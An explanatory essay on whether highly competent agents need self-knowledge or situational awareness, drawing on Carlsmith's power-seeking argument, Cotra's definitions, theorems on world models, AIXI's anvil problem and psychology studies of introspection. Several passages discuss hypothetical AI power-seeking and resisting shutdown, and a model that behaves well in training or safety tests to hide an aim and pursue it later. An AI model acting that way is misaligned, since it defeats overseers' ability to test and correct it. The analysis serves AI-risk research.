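# Whether high competence requires accurate self-knowledge or situational awareness

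## What is the claim, and which argument does it answer?

The claim is that high competence requires neither accurate self-knowledge nor situational awareness. It answers writers on AI risk, who often expect a highly competent system to have both. Self-knowledge is an agent's accurate beliefs about its processes, its abilities, or what kind of thing it is. Situational awareness, a related term from AI safety, is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether its developers are training, testing or deploying it, together with its use of that knowledge in acting. People, animals and machines do many hard things well while knowing little about themselves, and many tasks have the same right answer no matter who does them.

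The claim bears on one step in the argument for expecting danger from advanced AI. A system that plans to gain power over people must be able to work out that power would help it, which takes a fairly accurate picture of itself, its overseers and its surroundings. The usual reason for expecting a system to have this picture is that it is so useful that any highly capable system would end up with it. That reason is weaker if high competence doesn't require the picture. How much weaker depends on what the picture contains and what "require" means.

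### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lays the argument out in six premises that run from the feasibility of dangerous systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. The systems he worries about have three properties:

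1. Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as science, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Agentic planning. The system makes and carries out plans towards objectives on the basis of a model of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a planner. A text generator that writes a business plan on request does not, unless it chose that output to promote an objective of its own.
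3. Strategic awareness. The models the system plans with are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world would bring about.

Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Carlsmith gives a rough threshold. The system should be able to answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human can, and it should use the same models of the world when it plans. AlphaGo falls short of this threshold because it models only the game. A language model that understood power perfectly would also fall short if it didn't use that understanding when planning.

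The argument relies on this property at a later step. Carlsmith holds that power is useful for almost any objective, so a planner with a faulty objective will by default have a reason to seek it. But the planner must be able to recognise that reason. He describes a system in charge of an electrical grid which, in certain storms, sends current to one town and neglects another. That may do serious harm, but the harm stays local as long as the system does not try to get more computing power or to stop engineers from taking it off the grid.

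The definition requires little introspection. To work out how being switched off would affect a plan, a system has to represent that the plan depends on a particular machine that somebody can switch off, but it doesn't need to know how that machine computes anything.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems of this kind, and he puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a campaign all involve choosing actions by their likely results, in settings too new for much trial and error. He relates strategic awareness to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and spot routes to a goal. Buyers who want AI for business, military or political strategy will want that capacity.

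Another reason is that the cheapest way to automate a task may be to train one general system with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it, even if the task doesn't call for strategic awareness. Similarly, he says, if the only affordable wood is flammable, people who just want tables will make flammable ones. He adds that training on huge collections of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic position.

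Lastly, strategic awareness might arise as a byproduct of sophistication. If developers optimise a system hard for a harmless task, such as predicting text, it could develop planning and broad world models. It could also infer a strategically important fact from other facts that its designers thought were harmless.

He bases his case for usefulness on the structure of the tasks and does not measure how much worse a strategically unaware system would do. He also acknowledges how such reasoning can go wrong. His impression is that claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI systems that do X will need Y" have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little big-picture understanding, though one might have expected driving to require a lot. It was also unclear whether the systems that wrote code or played the video game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected those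 tasks to require high-level planning. The same reasoning, applied naively, would suggest that a squirrel burying nuts for the winter has a view of the future, which it may well lack.

He also cautions that translation and protein classification don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level of performance he was writing about. Specialised systems may need less of either, and a group of narrow systems might together do a chief executive's planning even if none has strategic awareness on its own. He lists unclear concepts such as "agentic planning" among the most likely ways for the whole argument to mislead. He says he would find it a substantial source of comfort if systems with all three properties turned out not to be uniquely useful, so the claim about competence targets the part of the argument he relies on most.

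The poor record is limited evidence, though. Carlsmith reports an impression and doesn't count cases. And when a claim that X *requires* Y turns out to be false, that shows X can be done without Y, but not whether Y would have helped.

### What "situational awareness" covers

Strategic awareness is about power, while situational awareness, the more common term in the literature, starts from the system's view of itself. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gave an influential definition of the latter in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, largely by rewarding it when human judges like its work. She defines situational awareness as a cluster of skills. The agent can refer to itself and make predictions about itself as something distinct from the rest of the world. It understands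 the outside forces that shaped it and still act on it. It knows where it stands relative to others who may have power over it, and how its actions affect them and the world.

Cotra treats situational awareness as a spectrum. Computer-controlled video game characters are at the bottom, with no sign of knowing that a world exists outside the game. Lab mice plausibly have some sense of themselves and of the humans who handle them, but no idea what an experiment is. Dogs seem to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. Alex would be further along than any of these, like a literature student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades. Cotra thinks "I am a machine learning model" would be about as obvious to Alex as that dropped objects fall, and that hiding all the evidence for it would drastically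 reduce Alex's economic value. That last claim repeats the usefulness argument, and she too gives no estimate.

Other sources define situational awareness differently. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets a much higher standard, which no dog comes close to meeting. A model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and hold all this as knowledge about itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) requires less. A system must be aware that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or deployment. The review lists this awareness as a precondition separate from capability and goal-directedness. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that some writers instead use the phrase to mean how well human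 institutions understand the state of AI.

With definitions this far apart, "does competence need situational awareness?" has no single answer. It helps to break the thing up.

### Five kinds of knowledge

An agent might know about any of the following.

- Its own processes. A cashier adds 38 and 47 in her head and can say correctly whether she carried a ten or rounded up and subtracted.
- Its abilities. A household robot knows that it can carry a tray upstairs and cannot carry a piano.
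- What it is. A chatbot reads that language models make up references, and takes the warning to apply to itself.
- Its circumstances. A trainee pilot knows whether she is in the simulator or in the air.
- How power works. A deputy minister can foresee what would follow if one office controlled both the budget and the police.

Self-knowledge is an agent's knowledge of its own processes, its abilities and what it is. Situational awareness is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and Cotra's definition also includes a good deal about power. Strategic awareness is mostly knowledge of how power works, plus enough of a self-model for the agent to understand its own position.

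Someone can easily have self-knowledge or situational awareness without the other. A deputy minister may have no idea how her brain does sums. A dog that waits until the kitchen is empty knows something important about its circumstances but nothing about being a mammal. On his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón complains that definitions of situational awareness tend to merge a general model of the world, which language models clearly have to some degree, with knowledge of oneself as a thing in that world, which is much harder to acquire.

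Philosophers use the term self-locating information for facts that tell an agent which thing in the world it is, and where and when it is. In an example that Berglund and colleagues borrow from a philosopher, Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, makes the same distinction for language models. A model could have plenty of third-party knowledge about how researchers evaluate models in general without being able to tell that somebody is evaluating *it*.

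A model may fail to act even on a fact it has stored. Berglund and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, for instance that one called Pangolin answers in German, and then asked it to respond as Pangolin would. When the training data only repeated each description, the model got close to 0% right. It began to succeed once the researchers restated the descriptions in many different wordings. This 2023 experiment used an older model and fictional chatbots, so it doesn't show how often newer systems have the same problem.

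This limits what any one piece of evidence can prove. If psychologists show that people are often wrong about why they chose one product over another, their finding concerns knowledge of processes. The same people still know that they are in a shop, what they can afford and who employs them. Similarly, a Go program can beat every human without any conception of power, but power plays no part in Go, so the program's success is weak evidence about a system that runs a negotiation.

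The argument for danger may require less self-knowledge than its critics suppose. Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses models that behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards. Such a model needs to understand that it is in a training process, but the report points out that it might not need many other details. It could reason that, whoever it is and whatever the year, it will probably advance its goals more if it scores well now and learns the rest later. So an AI isn't safe just because it doesn't know its own name, its maker or the date.

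### Three theses that are easy to confuse

People who say that competence doesn't require self-knowledge may mean any of three things.

Critics may mean that self-knowledge is not logically necessary, so that a system could in principle do the task without it. One working example establishes this for a given task, and the leading proponents of the risk argument largely concede it. *Scheming AIs* allows that coding, and perhaps some safety research, may not strictly need situational awareness. Nintil reports that Cotra agrees a system could in principle do science without it. Neither author claims logical necessity, so a critic who shows only this has not answered their argument.

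They may mean that a system without self-knowledge performs only slightly worse, which is the thesis most worth arguing about. It can be true of one task and false of another, and one could test it by comparing a system's performance with and without that knowledge. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a robot butler, which seems likely to do much worse without it. The butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to keep appointments, and what it can do to judge which jobs to accept. If systems could do the most valuable kinds of work nearly as well without such knowledge, Carlsmith's argument from usefulness would fail.

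Or they may mean that capable systems will in fact lack self-knowledge. This forecast doesn't follow from the claim that a system can lack self-knowledge and still perform well. Most adults can name several planets, though they will never need the names, because they happened to come across them. A model trained on internet text may pick up facts about itself in the same way. Carlsmith's points about techniques and byproducts amount to this argument, and Ricón and Cotra disagree over whether ordinary training would have that result. The forecast could also come true even if lacking self-knowledge hurt performance, if developers chose to withhold the information and accept the loss.

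### When is a fact worth knowing?

In decision theory, a fact is valuable to an agent only if learning it would change the agent's best action. We can use this test to judge how much an agent loses by not knowing something.

Knowing whether a sentence is part of an exam or a job doesn't help a translator put it into German, because the best translation is the same in both. Knowing the time does help someone catch the 9:15 train, since it is best to walk at 8:30 and run at 9:10.

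More exactly, let *x* be the unknown fact, *a* an action and *u(a, x)* how well the action turns out. The value of finding out *x* before acting is

value = E[ maxₐ u(a, x) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, x) ]

where E is the average over what the agent thinks *x* might be. The left-hand term is the average result of an agent that learns *x* and then picks the best action. The right-hand term is the result of an agent that must pick one action without knowing. If the same action is best whatever *x* turns out to be, the two are equal and the value is zero.

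Suppose an AI agent has an even chance of being able to do a job. Success earns 10 points, failure loses 10, and passing the job to a human earns 4. If the agent doesn't know whether it can do the job, trying earns 0 on average, so it passes the job on and gets 4. If it knew, it would try when able and pass the job on when not, for an average of 7, so the knowledge is worth 3 points. If passing the job on lost 12 points instead, trying would be better whether or not the agent could do the job, and the knowledge would be worth nothing.

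So the value of self-knowledge depends as much on the agent's options as on the agent itself. It also depends on the range of tasks considered. The date may be irrelevant to a hundred coding problems but decisive in the next, where a certificate expires at midnight. The test also assumes that the agent would use the fact well, and the Pangolin experiment gives some reason to question that assumption.

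What counts as "best" also depends on the agent's goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. A medical model whose only aim is to name the right disease should give the same answer whether a case comes from a hospital or a safety test, so knowing the source doesn't help it. If the model also had a second aim that its developers would remove if they found it, knowing the source would help it a great deal, because it would do best to hide that aim during the test and pursue it in the hospital.

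## Does any theorem say that a capable agent must model itself?

Carlsmith argued that a picture of one's own position is useful. A proof that capable agents must have one would be a much stronger argument. Several well-known theorems prove something similar about the environment. They show, under assumptions that vary a lot, that an agent that does well across enough situations must carry information about its environment. They don't show that it must model itself, because each theorem defines the boundary between agent and environment so that the agent has to model some facts about what it can do, but not its own workings.

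### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, define a regulator as whatever acts to hold outcomes steady against disturbances. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances are the bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. The regulator is the relevant part of his brain, and the system is everything else in the dynamics of bird and gun. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

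H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. A hunter who always misses therefore scores as well as one who always hits.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. If a regulator sometimes took different actions in the same state, with different results, shifting probability towards the more common result would lower the entropy, so it wasn't minimal. Any actions the regulator mixes in a given state must therefore lead to the same result, and the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Its actions are then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call that function a model.

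The good regulator theorem uses "model" in a much weaker sense than most people do. It requires only that the regulator's action be a function of the system's state, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that this function may be constant. A roof that keeps the floor dry by doing the same thing in all weathers would therefore count as a model of the weather. The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, thought the title of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. The theorem also allows for equally successful regulators that are not models even in this weak sense, though Conant and Ashby dismiss those regulators as needlessly complex.

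The system excludes the regulator by definition, so the theorem could not require a self-model even if its slogan were true. The list of disturbances includes the hunter's posture, so his body is part of the world his brain has to cope with.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator. They take a machine coupled to an environment and mark some states of the pair as good. The machine is a good regulator if there are starting points from which the pair never leaves the good states. An observer can then consistently attribute beliefs about the environment to the machine, and those beliefs update sensibly as sensor readings come in. They accept that the attributed model can be trivial. A doorstop, for example, qualifies with a single belief that never changes. The theorem therefore establishes little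 about any particular machine.

Their result is still useful here because it applies to organisms that regulate themselves, for example by keeping their body temperature steady, as well as to thermostats that regulate rooms. In both cases the model is of the environment, so on this account an animal can regulate itself without a model of itself.

Control theory has a stricter result called the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham formalised for linear systems in 1976. A controller that must cancel a disturbance completely, even when the machine's properties drift a little, has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, to cancel a steady hum, it needs an oscillator at the hum's frequency. For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes conditions under which engineers can build a regulator around such a copy. The copy reproduces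 an outside signal and includes nothing about how the controller works.

### What general agents must know

Newer theorems describe what an agent must have learned if it copes with new circumstances or goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The environment is a network of variables that affect one another. Somebody then alters the network, perhaps by fixing one variable or adding noise to another. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible one.

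The paper proves that, in almost all environments of the kind it studies, if an agent has no regret under any of a large set of such changes, an outsider could work out the causal network behind the score from the agent's decisions alone. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. The outsider mixes changes in varying proportions and notes where the agent's decision flips, which reveals how strong the causal links are.

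In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To rank these patients by risk without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem doesn't require the doctor to know how doctors reach diagnoses. It leaves out changes to the agent's own decision and assumes that the decision has no effect on the environment, as when a classifier labels a photograph. According to the paper, the proof should extend to decisions that do have effects. But the agent in the current theorem has no influence over its world, so the theorem can't show that the agent must understand power.

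Richens and colleagues drop that restriction. Their environment has a finite number of states, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The agent sees the state exactly and receives goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps it has to complete in order. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. From the behaviour of any such agent, an outsider can compute an estimate P̂ of each probability P that satisfies

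|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a true probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and by at most about 0.011 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks, even unreliably, must have learned an accurate model of what leads to what.

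The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. Its goal is to push ten times and achieve one of two outcomes, which it must choose before it starts: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. A perfect agent bets on "more than" when *r* is 0, 1 or 2 and switches to "at most" when *r* reaches 3. The value of *r* at which it switches reveals roughly how often the door opens, however the robot makes its choice.

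The result does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only what happens right after its next action, we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its behaviour, even if it behaves perfectly. A person with a ring of keys and only one try can do as well as possible by knowing which key is most likely to fit, without knowing how likely that is.

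The model partly includes the agent. Its probabilities describe what happens when this particular agent acts, so they contain some knowledge of the agent's abilities. The paper describes a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, and choosing well requires some idea of how its repairs turn out. The robot doesn't need to represent why its repairs fail, or that it is a robot. According to the paper, the theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it.

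The proof assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state. An agent can't return from being destroyed or permanently switched off, so the theorem doesn't cover environments where that can happen. This matters a great deal for AI risk because Carlsmith's planner needs to foresee such events, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent would.

Later papers relax other assumptions but keep this one when they recover the environment's probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average. He shows that an agent with a partial view of the world must remember enough to distinguish situations that call for different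 bets, and he repeats the exemption for short-sighted goals. He also states explicitly that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw a distinction its goals never test.

This is close to the test for the value of a fact. A theorem like Nayebi's would require an agent to track its battery level if its tasks depend on that level, but no theorem of this kind can require it to know whether it is in training unless some task depends on that.

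### An optimal agent outside its world

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, comes closest to showing that an agent can be as capable as possible with no model of itself. It has unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of which environment it is in. At each step it acts, and then it receives an observation and a reward. In Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) it serves as a gold standard for practical AI programs to aim at. Its rule for choosing the action at step *k* is

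aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^(−length(q))

where the square brackets give what each maximum or sum ranges over. The parts are easier to read from right to left.

- *q* is a computer program that might be the environment. The sum takes in every program that fits: given the actions from step 1 to step *m*, it must output exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program that contradicts what has already happened drops out.
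- 2^(−length(q)) is the weight of a program. A program of 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one of 12 bits gets 1/4,096, so simple explanations count for more.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until *m*, the last step that matters.
- Σ[oₘrₘ] averages over what the environment might send back at step *m*, and max[aₘ] picks the best action at that step. The dots repeat this pair for every step in between.
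- arg max[aₖ] returns the action now that leads to the highest total.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's history. The 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left, and the 12-bit program gives 1 for going right. AIXI goes left because it weights the shorter program four times as heavily.

By construction, no agent can expect more reward than AIXI under these weights. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Its claim to be optimal is weaker in other senses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, even in quite ordinary classes of environment, AIXI's success depends on the computer language used to measure program length. No real machine could run AIXI. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike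 and Hutter, 2017) shows that even a computation that keeps revising its answer forever would not settle on AIXI's choices, though it could settle on choices of nearly equal value.

The agent appears in the formula in only two ways. Its actions are inputs to the program *q*, and each "max" assumes that it will keep choosing the best action in the future. None of the candidate programs can contain the machine that evaluates the formula, because no program can compute what that machine does. AIXI is outside the world it models and interacts with it only through actions and observations. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter asked whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of being able to reason about its own thoughts.

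### The anvil problem

Because of this arrangement, AIXI can't represent its own destruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, claimed that it would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. According to *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, his reason is that AIXI cannot represent an outside event that changes how it computes. Every program it considers goes on accepting actions and returning observations until step *m*. AIXI could learn that a falling anvil makes the camera go dark, but it could not represent the possibility that it would no longer exist afterward. Watching an identical machine get crushed wouldn't help, because AIXI's own observations would continue as before.

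AIXI has the same trouble with being modified. It could point a sensor at the hardware that stores its memories and learn to predict the readings. But as *The Problem with AIXI* explains, it would still be certain that damage to its body can never corrupt those memories.

Hutter's suggested remedy is to have a human watch AIXI and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI could then learn to avoid lifting heavy things over its head without understanding why that is dangerous. But the remedy depends on the supervisor having the knowledge that AIXI lacks. The supervisor must recognise each new danger in time, since nobody can punish AIXI after the anvil lands.

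For a long time, people claimed that these failures occur without proving it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state the failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as one joint history.

AIXI therefore supports only the claim that an agent can choose perfectly without a self-model when nothing in the world can affect the machine that does the choosing. That condition roughly holds in a board game, but not for a robot in a foundry, where heat could damage its computer.

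*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats an agent that is part of its environment as the normal case. Such an agent is smaller than the world it has to model, so it can't hold a complete model of that world, including itself. Other parts of the world can alter it, and it can alter itself. The paper describes the problems this creates for making decisions, modelling the world, trusting successors and keeping the agent's own parts from working against each other. It shows that the standard theory leaves something out, but it doesn't measure how much this omission harms performance on ordinary tasks.

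### Agents that predict themselves

In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind defined Self-AIXI, which does have a self-model of a sort. AIXI searches through all its possible future choices and assumes that it will make the best one at every step. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will do from its past actions, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. Someone deciding whether to buy a gym membership plans like AIXI if she works out the ideal schedule and assumes she will keep to it, and like Self-AIXI if she predicts how often she will go from how often she went last year. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably of this second kind, because we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

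The original paper argued that Self-AIXI's choices become as good as AIXI's over time, provided its own way of acting is among the possibilities it considers. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that this argument rested on unjustified assumptions. It repairs the argument by having the agent occasionally try a random action, and proves that such an agent eventually gets close to the best achievable performance. The self-model thus replaces an exhaustive search, which matters a lot for any agent without the computing power to run one, but it doesn't make the agent better than AIXI.

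Self-AIXI's self-model is also narrow. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own behaviour separate from its beliefs about the environment, and does not treat itself as part of that environment. It can predict that it will pick up the anvil, but it cannot represent what the anvil would do to the machine making the prediction.

### Chess with and without a clock

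A real agent differs from AIXI most obviously in having limited time to think. *Goedel Machines*, which proposes programs that rewrite their own code, notes that AIXI generally needs unlimited computation for every new input.

A chess player with unlimited computation could follow every line to the end of the game and work backwards to find the moves that guarantee the best result. Those moves depend only on the position and the rules. They are the same whether the player is a grandmaster, a child or a computer, so knowing which it is would not help the player choose a move.

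Suppose the player now has one minute for its next six moves. If a routine move takes it five seconds, it can spend about half a minute extra on a hard decision. If a routine move takes ten seconds, it has no time to spare. How long it should think therefore depends on its own speed, which it can't learn by studying the board.

A chess player's best move also depends on how often the player makes mistakes. Suppose the player can choose a quiet move that surely draws, worth half a point, or a sharp attack that wins a full point if calculated correctly and otherwise loses. A player who gets such calculations right 80% of the time should attack, for an average of 0.8 points, while one who gets them right 30% of the time should take the draw. A player who doesn't know their own accuracy can't tell which move is better, much like the AI agent that didn't know whether it could do a job.

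The clock makes two facts about the player's abilities relevant, how fast it calculates and how often it makes mistakes. The player still has no use for knowing how it calculates or whether it is a person or a program. It doesn't even have to discover the two facts itself, since a programmer can measure a chess engine's speed and error rate and write them into its rules for using the clock.

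## Do competent people know why they do what they do?

The chess player with a clock needed to know how fast it calculated and how often it went wrong, but not how it calculated. Much the same is true of people. They often misreport the causes of their choices, though less often than many psychologists believe, and the mistake usually does them little harm. They also have only a rough idea of how good they are at things, which can be more harmful.

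### Four identical pairs of stockings

The classic evidence on whether people know their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked.

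People can also solve a hard problem without knowing what helped them. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when he pressed them. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found did not help. All of those people credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

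Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who explain themselves in this way do so by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, as anyone else could, rather than by looking inward. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files differed in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect a reader. In the table below, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and a negative number means that the two things compared tended to move in opposite directions.

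| What readers rated | Readers' reports against the real effects | Readers' reports against outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, because it is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore want a stricter test of whether people are aware of their own reasons, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has only a general description of the case. Philosophers call the extra information this would require "privileged access".

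Experts describe how they make judgments somewhat more accurately than shoppers do. When researchers asked stockbrokers and clinical psychologists how much weight they gave to various indicators, almost every study found that their answers matched their actual judgments to some degree. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training. A broker has learned how much a company's earnings should count, so she can state the rule without observing herself applying it, and she might describe another broker's judgments equally well. If so, her training has given her some accurate self-knowledge without privileged access to her own reasoning.

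### How much the classic studies prove

The correlations in the table are less reliable than they look, because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail in the file. Averages also hide differences between readers. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and endeared the applicant to another, both could report this correctly and the average effect would still be zero. Early critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the same experiment found evidence that readers did have some access to their reasons.

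Nisbett and Wilson also admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people in other studies may have been right that something else influenced them more than the detail the researchers had changed. The researchers say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

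*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stockings study on philosophical grounds, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may be right that she felt each pair in turn and that the last seemed the softest, even if she has no idea why it seemed so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but the shopper would need to know why the last pair seemed softest to predict or correct her own choices.

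She would have gained nothing by correcting her habit of favouring the right-hand end, since the stockings were all the same. If one pair had been better made, the habit would sometimes have led her to choose a worse one. Nisbett and Wilson think people who knew about such an influence would try to overcome it.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Some brain patients explain their actions wrongly because the information they acted on cannot reach the part of the brain that produces speech. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. What a patient sees on the left then reaches only the right half, which in most people cannot speak. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His left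 hand chose a shovel, which fit the snow, and his right hand chose a chicken, which fit the claw. When asked why he chose the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons. The patient's case shows that a person can choose correctly and explain the choice wrongly without noticing that anything is missing. It doesn't show how often healthy people do this, because they still have the connection that surgery removed in him.

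In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 healthy people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. For three of the 15, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked the same question. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something.

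Most people justified the choice they hadn't made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, while others gave a reason that fitted only the original, such as a smile, even though the woman in front of them looked solemn. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but kept quiet out of politeness.

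Later experiments repeated the trick with the taste of jam and the smell of tea, and people missed most of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports the same effect with investments, where more is at stake. Whether people noticed a swap depended partly on their financial sophistication. Of the responses from people who did not notice, 62% still followed their original preferences and 20% implied a significant change of preference. Many people therefore kept the preference behind their choice without noticing that the choice had been swapped.

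Johansson and colleagues suggest that people can do so little checking because they almost always get what they choose. Someone who reaches for a bottle of beer very seldom ends up holding a glass of milk. As long as that holds, people lose little by not comparing what they got with what they wanted. A buyer whose supplier sometimes sends the wrong part would lose a lot by not checking.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel extends the doubt from past choices to present experience. He argues that people make gross mistakes about what they are experiencing, even when they reflect carefully. For example, many people believe that they see a wide area in clear detail. But if they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they can't identify it until it is nearly in front of them. People are unlikely to be wrong about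 simpler experiences, such as the pain of a toe they have just stubbed. A false belief about the edges of vision also does little harm to a driver, because her eyes turn to whatever she needs to see.

### People who do know their reasons

The work on stockings and job applicants had few successors. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no research programme was continuing it. The best recent test of the same question gives a much more favourable answer.

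Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards people reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights for each person separately. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

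The score for homes was high partly because about half of those participants had relied on a single feature, and most of them could say which. Excluding that half lowers the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had added up several or relied on only one. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

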